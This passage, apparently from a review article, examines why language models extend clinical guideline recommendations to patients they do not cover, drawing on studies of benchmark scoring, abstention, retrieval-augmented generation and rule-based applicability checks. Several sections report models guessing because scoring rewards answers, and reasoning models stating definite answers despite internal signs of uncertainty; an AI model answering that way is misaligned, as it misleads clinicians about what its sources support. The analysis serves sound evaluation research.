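The evidence is mixed on whether models read generics as universal statements. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven medium-sized open models on generics paired with exceptions. The models mostly handled the exceptions as people would, which suggests that they do not simply read generics as universal. They became inconsistent when the researchers added examples, even ones that supported the generic or had nothing to do with it. Peters and colleagues cite later work by Allaway in which models did confuse generics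 with universal statements.

The USPSTF's graded sentence specifies ages and a risk threshold, so it is not a generic. This cause can therefore apply only once those limits have been lost, or if general statements about statins in the training data outweigh the panel's wording. It helps explain why losing a limit is so harmful. A doctor who reads "statins are recommended for adults at high risk" may suspect that the panel set an age range, and the ratings suggest that a model is less likely to read it as cautiously.

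### Scoring that favours an answer

Developers compare models on benchmarks and often train them further with rewards for correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the usual scoring teaches models to guess.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected score from guessing is

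p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

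They propose that a test should state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for a guess at three levels of confidence.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 points (t = 0.9) |
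|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers aren't penalised, a model should answer even when it is probably wrong. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, which is closer to how a hospital might weigh a dangerous recommendation, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

The argument needs some adjustment for guidelines, because "The USPSTF makes no recommendation about starting a statin at 79" is a correct statement about patient B, and a test with a good answer key would give it full credit. But the guideline benchmarks described earlier include only patients whom a recommendation covers, so a reply that the guideline does not cover the patient always loses the point.

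Adding a few uncovered patients to a test would not remove the incentive to overgeneralise. Suppose a test has 90 covered patients and 10 uncovered ones, and a model recalls the recommendations perfectly but cannot tell the two groups apart. It scores 90 if it always gives the recommendation and 10 if it always reports a gap. Even a fair answer key still rewards overgeneralisation when gaps are rare in the test and the model is bad at recognising them.

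Kalai and colleagues trace other errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays in their example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from related facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Exclusions in little-known guidelines are somewhat similar, since a model that has barely encountered one has little else to infer it from. The USPSTF's upper age limit of 75 probably appears in the training text many times, so this explanation is weaker for patient B.

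#### Whether training changes abstention

The arithmetic shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, but not whether real training has this effect. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark whose 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as those that lack essential information, rest on a false assumption or have no known answer. They tested 20 models and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They counted caveats and partial answers as abstention.

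Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models given further training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their working often contained expressions of uncertainty, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had an internal signal that a problem had no solution, but their answers did not mention it.

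Kirichenko and colleagues came closest to testing the incentive itself. They used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training beyond the first stage improved abstention overall, though not on questions with missing context. But the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of right-or-wrong scoring. The result fits their argument well, although training stages can also differ in ways other than scoring.

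These models date from 2024 and early 2025. A smaller model judged whether each answer was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample labelled by people. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a similar pattern in small models answering medical questions with an explicit option to abstain. Most of them rarely chose that option, even though they got many of the questions wrong.

This incentive explains Johnson and Gaissmaier's results on the USPSTF's topics less well. A model trained to guess should commit to an answer, but nearly all the answers in their study were hedged. Perhaps the incentive affects test questions more than conversations, or the invitation to give hypothetical advice cancelled it out. The incentive better explains why a model might fail to report a gap than why it might sound confident.

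### A familiar case with one unusual detail

Patient B has hypertension and a high ten-year risk, and the clinician is asking about a statin. Everything in the question except the patient's age, 79, matches the standard case for prescribing one. A model that responds to the overall resemblance can easily give the age too little weight.

Psychologists call a similar habit in people the Einstellung effect. A familiar problem brings a familiar solution to mind, which then gets in the way of a better one. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke this effect in models. They used three methods:

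- Combining familiar cues with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain.
- Leaving out information that a doctor would need before acting. About half of the questions include an option to seek more information.
- Giving a number close to a well-known treatment threshold, along with context that makes the usual threshold inapplicable.

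The last method is closest to patient B's case. B's ten-year risk is well over the threshold for a statin, but the recommendation that sets this threshold only covers patients up to age 75.

Five physicians answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. One question involved an unreliable blood pressure reading in a patient with an amputated limb. o1 followed the usual advice to measure again and supported this with the false claim that special cuffs exist for taking blood pressure on the forehead.

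Kim and colleagues also ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days to vary the wording slightly. The models' answers were much more consistent than they were accurate. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to catch this kind of error, although it can reveal answers that vary at random.

Kim and colleagues did not pair each question with a version that lacked the unusual detail, so they could not show how many of the errors the detail caused. The models did far better on ordinary clinical questions from another benchmark, which supports the explanation, but those questions differed in many other ways. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally shown that their questions measure the Einstellung effect. The physicians also got a third of the answers wrong, and on 20 questions most of them answered incorrectly.

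The models in that study are now old, but *MedEinst* (2026) found the same kind of failure in GPT-5 and two other reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, when a diagnosis depended on one decisive piece of evidence. It sorts the failures into three types, which would look quite different from one another in an answer about patient B.

| Failure in *MedEinst* | What it would look like for patient B |
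|---|---|
| The model never mentions the decisive evidence | The answer recommends a statin and omits B's age |
| The model mentions it but defaults to the likeliest diagnosis | The answer notes that B is 79 and recommends a statin anyway |
| The model invents a mechanism to explain the evidence away | The answer claims that the age limit does not apply to people with hypertension |

Having a model restate the patient's age would help with the first type but do little for the other two. The third type is particularly misleading because it resembles the reasoning that would justify extending a recommendation, but is based on something made up.

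*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from four kinds of clinical inference task. Models often had the relevant medical knowledge but relied on shortcuts tied to the wording of the problem. This is consistent with the CPGBench result that models recognise far more recommendations than they follow. The paper also argues that larger models alone will not solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, since newer models' answers matched USPSTF recommendations more often in Johnson and Gaissmaier's study, although that study did not isolate unusual details.

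### A question that assumes a recommendation exists

The question "What does the USPSTF recommend for my 79-year-old patient?" presupposes that the panel recommends something. For patient B that is false, so a good answer has to correct the assumption first. In the training text, a recommendation probably follows this kind of question more often than a correction does, which would make a recommendation the more likely reply. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what their users seem to believe, could also make a recommendation more likely.

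The evidence for this cause is thin. AbstentionBench includes questions with false premises, and Qwen 2.5 32B still had difficulty with them, although it was one of the two models that abstained best on average. The difficulty varied between models. OpenAI's o1 did worse than GPT-4o on average but better on two of the false-premise sets. These questions were not about clinical guidelines, where users may be more inclined to trust that an official answer exists.

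In the hernia study, GPT-5.1 gave advice where the human panel had given none, which is compatible with this explanation. But the researchers did not test what happened when the model was first asked whether the evidence was good enough to support any recommendation, so the form of the questions may not have affected the result.

A simple test would be to ask a model both "What does the USPSTF recommend?" and "Does the USPSTF make a recommendation for this patient and, if so, what is it?" about the same patient. If the model reported the gap much more often with the second wording, the first wording's presupposition that a recommendation exists would be part of the cause. The test would also need to include patients the guideline covers, because the second wording hints that there may be no recommendation and could increase over-refusal.

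### Which causes researchers have tested

The best evidence that something causes an error comes from changing it and seeing whether the error changes too. Peters and Chin-Yee found that changing the prompt or temperature changed how often models dropped the limits on a conclusion. Their results show that this error depends on how people use a model, but they don't show what happens inside the model to produce it. Changing the wording of claims also affected ratings of how widely the claims apply, though no patient's treatment depended on those ratings. The Tülu comparison is a partial test of the incentive to answer, and the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' paper is only a proposal.

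The other two causes are plausible but have less evidence. The mARC-QA questions have no matched controls. *MedEinst* uses counterfactual cases, which better isolate the effect of one detail, but they concern diagnosis. That a presupposition influences guideline answers is mostly inferred from general questions.

All five could contribute to the same wrong answer about patient B, and the matched pairs proposed earlier could help separate them. A tester could put the panel's exact sentence in the prompt and require the model to quote it before answering. If the model then stopped recommending a statin for patients over 75, restatement was probably the main problem. If it quoted "40 to 75" correctly and still recommended the statin, it had failed to apply the limit it quoted.

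## Why retrieving the guideline does not fully prevent it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model the guideline's text, so it doesn't have to rely on memory for the wording. This prevents many errors but works less well against overgeneralisation, because the retrieved text may lack the eligibility criteria, and a model can misapply criteria even when they are in its prompt.

### What retrieval fixes

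Some of the best evidence for retrieval comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on a 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Each model answered the study's 50 questions with and without retrieval, so a difference between the two sets of answers could not come from one model being better than another. The retrieval system cut the guideline into chunks of about 400 tokens and added the five best matches to the prompt. Another language model scored the answers, which were not labelled to show whether they had used the guideline.

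With retrieval, the rate of hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%, and the improvement was consistent across all five models. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale (confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80), with most of the gain in the weaker models.

Three specialists also rated the answers and found almost the same gain in accuracy. But when asked to guess which answers had used retrieval, they were right 98.5% of the time, even with the citations removed. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the automated scores, though they acknowledge that the automated judge agreed closely with the specialists and could share their bias.

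The fall from 42% to 4% is large because a model without the guideline has to produce recommendation numbers and grades from memory, while a model with the guideline can copy them. The benchmark is much less informative about overgeneralisation. Of its 50 questions, 39 asked for facts from the guideline or for the strength of a recommendation, and only five described a patient. The researchers also took every correct answer from the guideline, so probably none of the questions described a patient the guideline does not cover.

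### Patient C in a RAG system

Suppose the clinician treating patient C, the 35-year-old with diabetes, asks a RAG system that contains the USPSTF statin statement whether the panel recommends a statin.

#### Cutting the text

Before retrieval, the system cuts the guideline into chunks, which are usually short. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, for example, describes a system that divided two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries into 770 chunks of at most 1,024 characters, roughly a paragraph each.

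The USPSTF's graded recommendation statement specifies ages 40 to 75, so a retrieved chunk that contains the whole statement includes the age limits. But a passage about diabetes as a risk factor may not repeat the ages, and the population is described under a separate heading. If the search finds only the diabetes passage, nothing in the prompt shows that the recommendations start at age 40.

Many systems overlap neighbouring chunks to avoid losing text at the boundaries. Vollmer and colleagues used an overlap of 64 tokens, which is a sentence or two. This can keep a recommendation together with a criterion that falls just across a boundary, but not with one several pages away.

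Cutting a document into chunks also affects the search. A standard system converts each chunk to numbers separately, which can leave out definitions and other evidence from elsewhere in the document, according to *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026). In *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), standard search methods did much worse when finding the right passage required information from the rest of the document.

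*Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four methods of splitting text for retrieval, using 30 real questions about recovery from nose surgery and keeping the rest of the system the same. Splitting at a fixed length gave the worst results. The best method split the text by meaning and added short headings, but only half of its answers were fully accurate. Splitting the text into single factual statements worked well for narrow questions but sometimes lost the context needed for questions with several parts.

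In the other study, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, the researchers split a textbook into fixed-length pieces, which produced clipped phrases and scraps of page headers. The search succeeded on eight of ten test questions with these pieces, and on all ten when the researchers split the text by meaning.

A recommendation separated from the population it applies to has lost its context in much the same way. However, none of these studies counted lost eligibility criteria, so how often this happens with guidelines is unknown. Adding context to each chunk might help, but *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites mixed results.

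#### Searching for the nearest passage

A basic search returns a fixed number of chunks, even if none applies to the patient. For C, the chunks would probably include the grade B recommendation, the grade C recommendation and a passage about diabetes.

Requiring a minimum similarity score would probably not help much. If C were 45 instead of 35, the question would differ by one digit and match nearly the same passages about equally well, but that digit determines whether C is in the age range of the recommendations.

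Search becomes harder when a system covers more than one guideline. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that searched research abstracts, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. The study compared how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieval, answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations of the retrieved passages, the models' use of them and the final answers.

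Experts judged only 22% of the top 16 retrieved passages relevant, and those passages supported only 33% of the statements a correct answer needed. The models also selected poorly from the passages. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant ones, and more than half of those it used were irrelevant. Retrieval reduced the factual accuracy of its answers by up to 6%.

This result and the German one look like opposites, but they came from very different tasks. Vollmer and colleagues wrote questions about one guideline and searched only that guideline, and their search had a recall of 92% within its top five passages. The 80,502 annotations point to a risk with large mixed collections, where a passage about the right disease may come from a source unrelated to the guideline. Experts agreed only moderately on which statements were factually correct, so the 6% is less certain than the figures on retrieval.

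#### Silence cannot be retrieved

Better search would help with patient B, because there is an I statement to find. For patient C, the USPSTF's text contains no sentence such as "this guideline does not address people under 40". The closest passage is the panel's request for research on statins at younger ages. A careful reader could take that as a hint that the panel had too little evidence, but C's clinician would not learn from it that there is no recommendation.

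Confirming that a guideline has no recommendation for a patient requires checking all of it. The German guideline on narrowed neck arteries was split into 490 chunks, so a search that returns five would give the model about 1% of the document. If none of the five covers the patient, either the guideline has no recommendation or the search missed it, and the model's prompt can look the same in both cases.

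Suppose clinicians ask about 100 patients, 90 of whom the guideline covers. If the search misses the right passage for 8% of the covered patients, the model will have no fitting passage for about seven of them, or for any of the ten uncovered patients. If it reports a gap in each of these cases, about four in ten of its reports will be over-refusals, because the guideline does cover those patients. The model could reduce over-refusals by giving the nearest recommendation instead, but it would then overgeneralise for the ten uncovered patients.

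Putting the whole guideline in the prompt avoids this dilemma if the document is short enough, but the MEGA-CDP tests showed that a model can still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Answering from insufficient context

Five chunks about statins are on the right topic for patient C but lack the information the clinician needs. This is called insufficient context, a term from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. A program can therefore classify the context without knowing the correct answer. The definition does not allow a reader to add missing connections, so a text that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born.

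By this definition, the I statement is sufficient context for a question about patient B. For patient C, probably only the whole statement is sufficient, because the correct answer is that it contains no recommendation for that patient.

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions and found that they abstained less often when they had retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
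|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this change is welcome, since the retrieved text often contained the answer. But when it did not, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. They also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, sometimes because they had learned the answer in training and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess.

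An answer from memory could mislead C's clinician even if the treatment is right. For example, a model that reproduces advice from the 2026 cholesterol guideline could attribute it to the USPSTF because the USPSTF's text is in the prompt.

#### Why a near match is worse than nothing

On-topic passages seem to make models more willing to answer than irrelevant ones do. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced the passages that supported the answer to a legal question. The refusal rate was 95% with random passages, but only 74% to 77% with passages found by three common search methods, which were on topic but lacked the answer. A search of a clinical guideline will nearly always return on-topic passages, so the lower figures are more relevant here.

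*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) found a similar effect with medical text. The questions asked which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules out its use, and offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Some passages named the exact disease, some named only its broader family, and others, called silent, named neither. In one question about lovastatin, a statin, the correct answer was familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the passage mentioned only hyperlipidaemia in general.

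| Model | Abstained, silent passage | Abstained, family named | Answers correct, family named | Answers correct, exact disease named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 95.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 45.5% | 83.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 90.6% |

The last two columns give accuracy only on the questions the model answered. All three models abstained much less often when the passage named the disease family, and about half of their answers in that case were wrong.

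Some passages accompanied harder questions than others, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each question with and without its passage. Across the three models, a silent passage raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, while a passage with the family name raised it by only 14.7.

The researchers also took 130 questions whose passages named the exact disease and edited those passages in two ways. One version replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned it. The models' abstention rate was 17.4 points lower with the family name than with the deletion. The questions and answer options were identical, so this is good evidence that the family name itself made the models more willing to guess.

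A chunk that mentions statins for "adults with diabetes" but omits the ages is similarly too general for patient C. It is accurate and clearly relevant, but it doesn't establish whether the recommendation covers someone aged 35. The comparison is imperfect because the models in the study were small and their typical error was to pick the wrong specific disease from a broad family, whereas a model that overgeneralises extends advice from one group of patients to another. The effect also varied between models. In the comparison with and without passages, Qwen2.5 7B showed almost no difference between the two types of passage.

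#### Filling the gap from memory

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how often models add information that their reference text does not contain. The models answered three-part questions on immigration, university admissions and software, using text that usually covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%.

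He then added an instruction to the prompt to answer only from the material and to point out anything it did not cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%. These models could keep to the material, but usually didn't unless instructed to.

Most of the errors that remained made the material sound stronger than it was. For example, given a text in which most programmes require a certain English test score, a model might answer that the score was required. Dropping "most" from an admissions rule is much like dropping "40 to 75" from a recommendation, and is harder to spot than an invented fact. One judge model found some kind of added claim in 2% of Claude's answers and 8% of Llama's on the parts the material covered. A stronger judge found one in 17% and 19%.

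The study is a single-author pilot with 30 cases, none of them medical. Rayeed and colleagues had less success when they told models not to answer if a passage named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those passages, but it also rose by 9.1 points on passages that named the exact disease. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is not clear why the instruction worked in one and not in the other.

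Whether retrieval prevents overgeneralisation may depend on how much the model learned about the topic in training. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained correctly when a retrieved chunk was incomplete, but they often hallucinated when a question was ambiguous and general knowledge could supply an answer. Medical writing often covers statins, so a model has plenty of general knowledge to draw on when answering C's clinician.

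### When the criteria are in the prompt

A study of prostate cancer screening shows how a model can fail even when the search works. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system to advise on the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test, a blood test for early signs of prostate cancer. The system used a 239-page European guideline and a 47-page American one.

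The system began with fixed rules. A model extracted the patient's age and illnesses, and a calculator used them to estimate whether he would live another ten years. If he probably would not, the system stopped and did not recommend screening, in line with the guidelines. It also stopped for men older than 72. For everyone else, it retrieved passages from both guidelines, wrote a recommendation from each and combined the two.

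A urology fellow supervised by two consultants wrote 44 fictional cases. The researchers ran the system five times on each case. Five junior clinicians answered the same cases, first from memory and then with any references they liked.

| | Correct answers | Errors when screening was not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| RAG system | 210 of 220 (95.5%) | 0 of 45 |
| Junior clinicians with references | 163 of 220 (74.1%) | 10 of 45 |
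| Junior clinicians without references | 137 of 220 (62.3%) | 17 of 45 |

The system did much better than the clinicians, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. With references available, the clinicians spent an average of 28 seconds on a case, only five seconds more than without them, so they can hardly have consulted the guidelines in much depth. The system gave the same recommendation in all five runs of every case, so its 220 answers amount to 44 results, of which two were wrong. With so few cases, its true accuracy on similar ones could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

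The last column is the most relevant to overgeneralisation because it concerns men who should not have had a screening test. The system made no errors there, but its fixed rules may have stopped many of these cases before a model wrote any advice, so the result does not show that a model would have recognised who was ineligible. The guidelines also address these men, so they were not in a coverage gap.

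#### A man with a PSA of 2.8

One of the two failed cases involved a 55-year-old man with a PSA of 2.8 ng/mL. The result was normal, so the correct advice was to test him again at the usual interval, but the system recommended an unnecessary repeat test.

The search retrieved a single chunk of the European guideline that contained both the usual threshold of 3.0 ng/mL and the advice to consider a repeat test after a few weeks if the PSA was "moderately elevated", which the guideline described as up to 10. Together, these imply that "moderately elevated" means from 3 to 10. The model did not make the connection and applied the advice to a man with a PSA of 2.8.

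The guideline covered this patient, but the model gave him a recommendation whose criterion he did not meet and cited the guideline as its basis. Another recommendation in the guideline did apply to him. The answer still meets the definition of overgeneralisation. Better search would not have prevented it, because both parts of the criterion were already in the prompt.

The model made a different mistake with the American guideline. It correctly found the interval of two to four years for men aged 50 to 69, but treated 2.8 as elevated. Nothing in the retrieved text supported this, so Tung and colleagues classed it as a hallucination. Both errors led to the same wrong advice, so comparing the answers from the two guidelines would not have revealed the problem. Rerunning the case would not have helped either, since all five runs failed.

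#### A man of 72

The other failure was the opposite, a missed recommendation. A 72-year-old man had strong risk factors for prostate cancer, and screening was appropriate for him. The system never recommended it, because the fixed rules excluded him before his case reached the model.

Tung and colleagues attribute this to the rule-based life expectancy calculator. As they describe it, the age rule excludes only men older than 72, so it should not have excluded him on its own. Either way, the rules had no exception for a man at unusually high risk. Fixed rules that keep a model from recommending a test to ineligible patients can also exclude a patient who needs it.

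#### Questions about individual patients

Other studies also find that RAG systems do worse when a patient's details matter. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025) tested systems on 130 questions based on 13 neurology guidelines. Retrieval made the answers more accurate, but some were still potentially harmful, and the systems did worse on case-based questions than on knowledge questions.

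This fits the PSA result. A model can often answer a knowledge question by repeating the retrieved passage, but for a case it also has to compare the passage with the patient. Case questions can also be harder for other reasons, such as longer descriptions, so the neurology result alone does not show that models fail at the comparison.

### Questions outside the guideline

An antibiotic-advice chatbot provides a small test of whether a RAG system can detect when its guidelines don't apply. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reports that Eyre and colleagues restricted the chatbot to one hospital's antibiotic guidelines. The chatbot attempted 93% of 200 simulated cases, and 87% of those answers were fully correct. Without the guidelines, the locally run model got only 11% fully correct, and a more advanced general model got 46%. Local guidelines depend on which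 infections are common and which drugs still work in the area, so a model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

The chatbot did worse in complex cases, particularly when a patient had poor kidney function. This is worrying because kidney function often determines which antibiotic and dose are safe.

Infection specialists also wrote 66 questions, nine of which were outside the scope of the guidelines. The chatbot recognised five of the nine and advised the user to consult a specialist, but it missed the other four. Because there were only nine such questions, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

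The four failures resemble the errors that a test of overgeneralisation would count, but they are not necessarily overgeneralisations. A chatbot that does not recognise that a question falls outside its guidelines might extend a real recommendation, answer from general knowledge or invent something. If the guidelines omit the topic altogether, there may be no related recommendation to extend.

To separate these errors, researchers need to record which passages the system retrieved and check whether they contained the relevant criteria. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of RAG in healthcare. Of these, 140 (89.2%) took place entirely offline, 45 (28.7%) formally evaluated safety, and only 47 (29.9%) evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer. If one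 of these systems recommended a statin for patient C, most of the studies could not show whether the age limit was missing from the prompt or the model had ignored it. Better search could help with a missing limit, but if the model ignored it, a separate check has to compare the limit with C's age.

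## Automated checks on whether a recommendation applies

Software can run an applicability check in five steps, before the user sees any advice.

1. List the criteria. The list has to come from the whole guideline, including any notes on the population. Each exclusion becomes a requirement, such as "no known familial hypercholesterolaemia".
2. Compare each criterion with the record, and mark it met, not met or unknown.
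3. If any criterion is not met, withhold the recommendation and look for another one in the guideline that covers the patient. If there is none, report the gap. The software may then offer an extension, labelled as one and with reasons.
4. If no criterion has failed but at least one is unknown, ask for the missing fact and return to step 2.
5. If all the criteria are met, release the recommendation with its strength and certainty.

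The table shows the check for the grade B statin recommendation applied to patients A to D. Patient B has hypertension and a ten-year risk of 30%, patient D has dyslipidaemia and a ten-year risk of 11%, and nobody has estimated patient C's risk.

| Criterion | A, aged 58 | B, aged 79 | C, aged 35 | D, aged 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cardiovascular disease | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Aged 40 to 75 | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
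| At least one of the four risk factors | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Ten-year risk of 10% or more | Met | Met | Unknown | Met |
| LDL cholesterol no higher than 190 mg/dL | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| No known familial hypercholesterolaemia | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Result | Release the recommendation | Report the I statement | Report that the panel makes no recommendation under 40 | Report the exclusion and point to another guideline |

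Patient C shows why step 3 comes before step 4. C's ten-year risk is unknown, but no value could make a 35-year-old eligible, so asking for it would waste the clinician's time. C will turn 40 in five years, so a suitable label is "possibly eligible in future", which comes from the trial-matching system in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025). The system's other labels are eligible now, not eligible, and in need of more information.

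For D, the check works only if step 1 picked up the separate note on the population.

The three gaps also need three different messages. *PassiveQA* (2026), a general question-answering system, uses ordinary code to select the reason for a refusal before a model writes the refusal. For example, the source may not cover the topic, or it may cover the topic but the user could not supply the missing information. A guideline system could use the same design to tell B's clinician that the evidence is insufficient and D's clinician that the guideline excludes D.

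Missing information is harder to handle than it appears in the table. The last criterion concerns *known* familial hypercholesterolaemia, so a record that does not mention the disease satisfies it, but a record with no LDL measurement does not satisfy the LDL criterion. The software therefore needs a rule for each criterion that specifies whether missing information counts as a "no" or as an unknown.

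### Comparing criteria with the record

Researchers have tested step 2 mostly on clinical trials, which also have lists of entry criteria. In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared JEV with Qwen Flash on 2,048 pairs of a patient and a criterion. JEV takes a record, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Qwen Flash, an ordinary language model, had to reply with one of the permitted labels. The labels were "met", "not met" and "insufficient information", with "not applicable" added for one of the three datasets.

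| Dataset | Pairs | JEV correct | Qwen Flash correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT (mostly synthetic patient summaries, real trial criteria) | 774 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| MIMIC-III (questions about hospital notes) | 322 | 75.5% | 56.2% |
| MIMIC-IV (16 recurring questions about hospital records) | 952 | 91.0% | 91.7% |

The large difference on MIMIC-III came mainly from questions that the notes lacked the facts to answer. For 142 of the 322 questions, the correct label was "insufficient information". JEV gave that label to 56.3% of them and Qwen Flash to 9.9%, so Qwen Flash answered "met" or "not met" for about 128 questions that the notes could not settle. In an applicability check, that error would cause step 4 to be skipped, and the clinician would not be told that a fact was missing.

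Letting Qwen Flash reason before it answered did not clearly help. On the TrialGPT pairs it gained 19 correct labels overall but lost six correct "insufficient information" labels, and on MIMIC-IV it gained one and lost five.

A longer record can also make the problem worse. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) has 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's record does not state. Four models wrongly answered 1% to 12% of them when given only the most recent visit, and 9% to 30% when given the full history. A long history contains more facts that resemble the missing one. However, shortening the record could remove an old diagnosis that excludes the patient.

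Small error rates on each criterion add up when a recommendation has six criteria. Suppose software marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time, roughly as in the MIMIC-IV test, and its errors are independent. For a patient the guideline covers, it marks all six correctly 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In the other 47% of cases, it would hold back the recommendation or ask a needless question. For a patient who fails one criterion, the software releases the recommendation only if it wrongly marks that criterion as met and marks the other five as met too, which happens at most 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁵).

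Requiring every criterion to be met prevents overgeneralisation well, but most errors in checking the criteria then lead to over-refusal, where a recommendation is withheld from a patient it covers. In practice, these errors are probably not independent. Ordinary code can compare an age with a limit almost perfectly if the age is in a structured field, so it makes sense to use code for numerical criteria and a model only for criteria that need interpretation.

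### Guidelines as executable rules

Step 1 requires a complete list of criteria. Developers can convert the guideline once into rules that a program runs, instead of asking a model to find the criteria for every question. People have done this conversion by hand for decades, but it is slow.

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert guidelines into executable rules. The model first listed the diseases, symptoms and procedures in the text, then the relations between them, and finally wrote the rules in a logic programming language. In one of the paper's examples, the clinician should offer a particular type of CT scan if a patient has obstructive jaundice. The method produced 40 rules from guidance on pancreatic cancer and 56 from guidance on lung cancer. Three clinicians compared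 each rule with the original text and judged most of the recommendations correctly translated.

The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. A model extracted the facts from each description, and a program applied the rules. Precision was 0.894, so about one in ten of the system's recommendations was not in the reference answers. Recall was 0.766, so the system missed nearly a quarter of the recommendations in the reference answers. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these errors to patient facts that the model missed or wrongly added, the same difficulty He and colleagues measured. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, and all had pancreatic cancer, so the test provides little evidence about patients the guidance does not cover.

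#### When the rule itself is too broad

The most common translation error was leaving out a key component of an otherwise plausible rule. In one case, the model wrote that a patient needs "surveillance" without stating that the surveillance was for pancreatic cancer. In others, it dropped the word "urgent". These omissions make the advice vaguer, but leaving out one of a rule's conditions would extend the advice to more patients. If the model dropped the last two statin criteria, the program would give D the grade B recommendation every time, because the rule itself would already be too broad.

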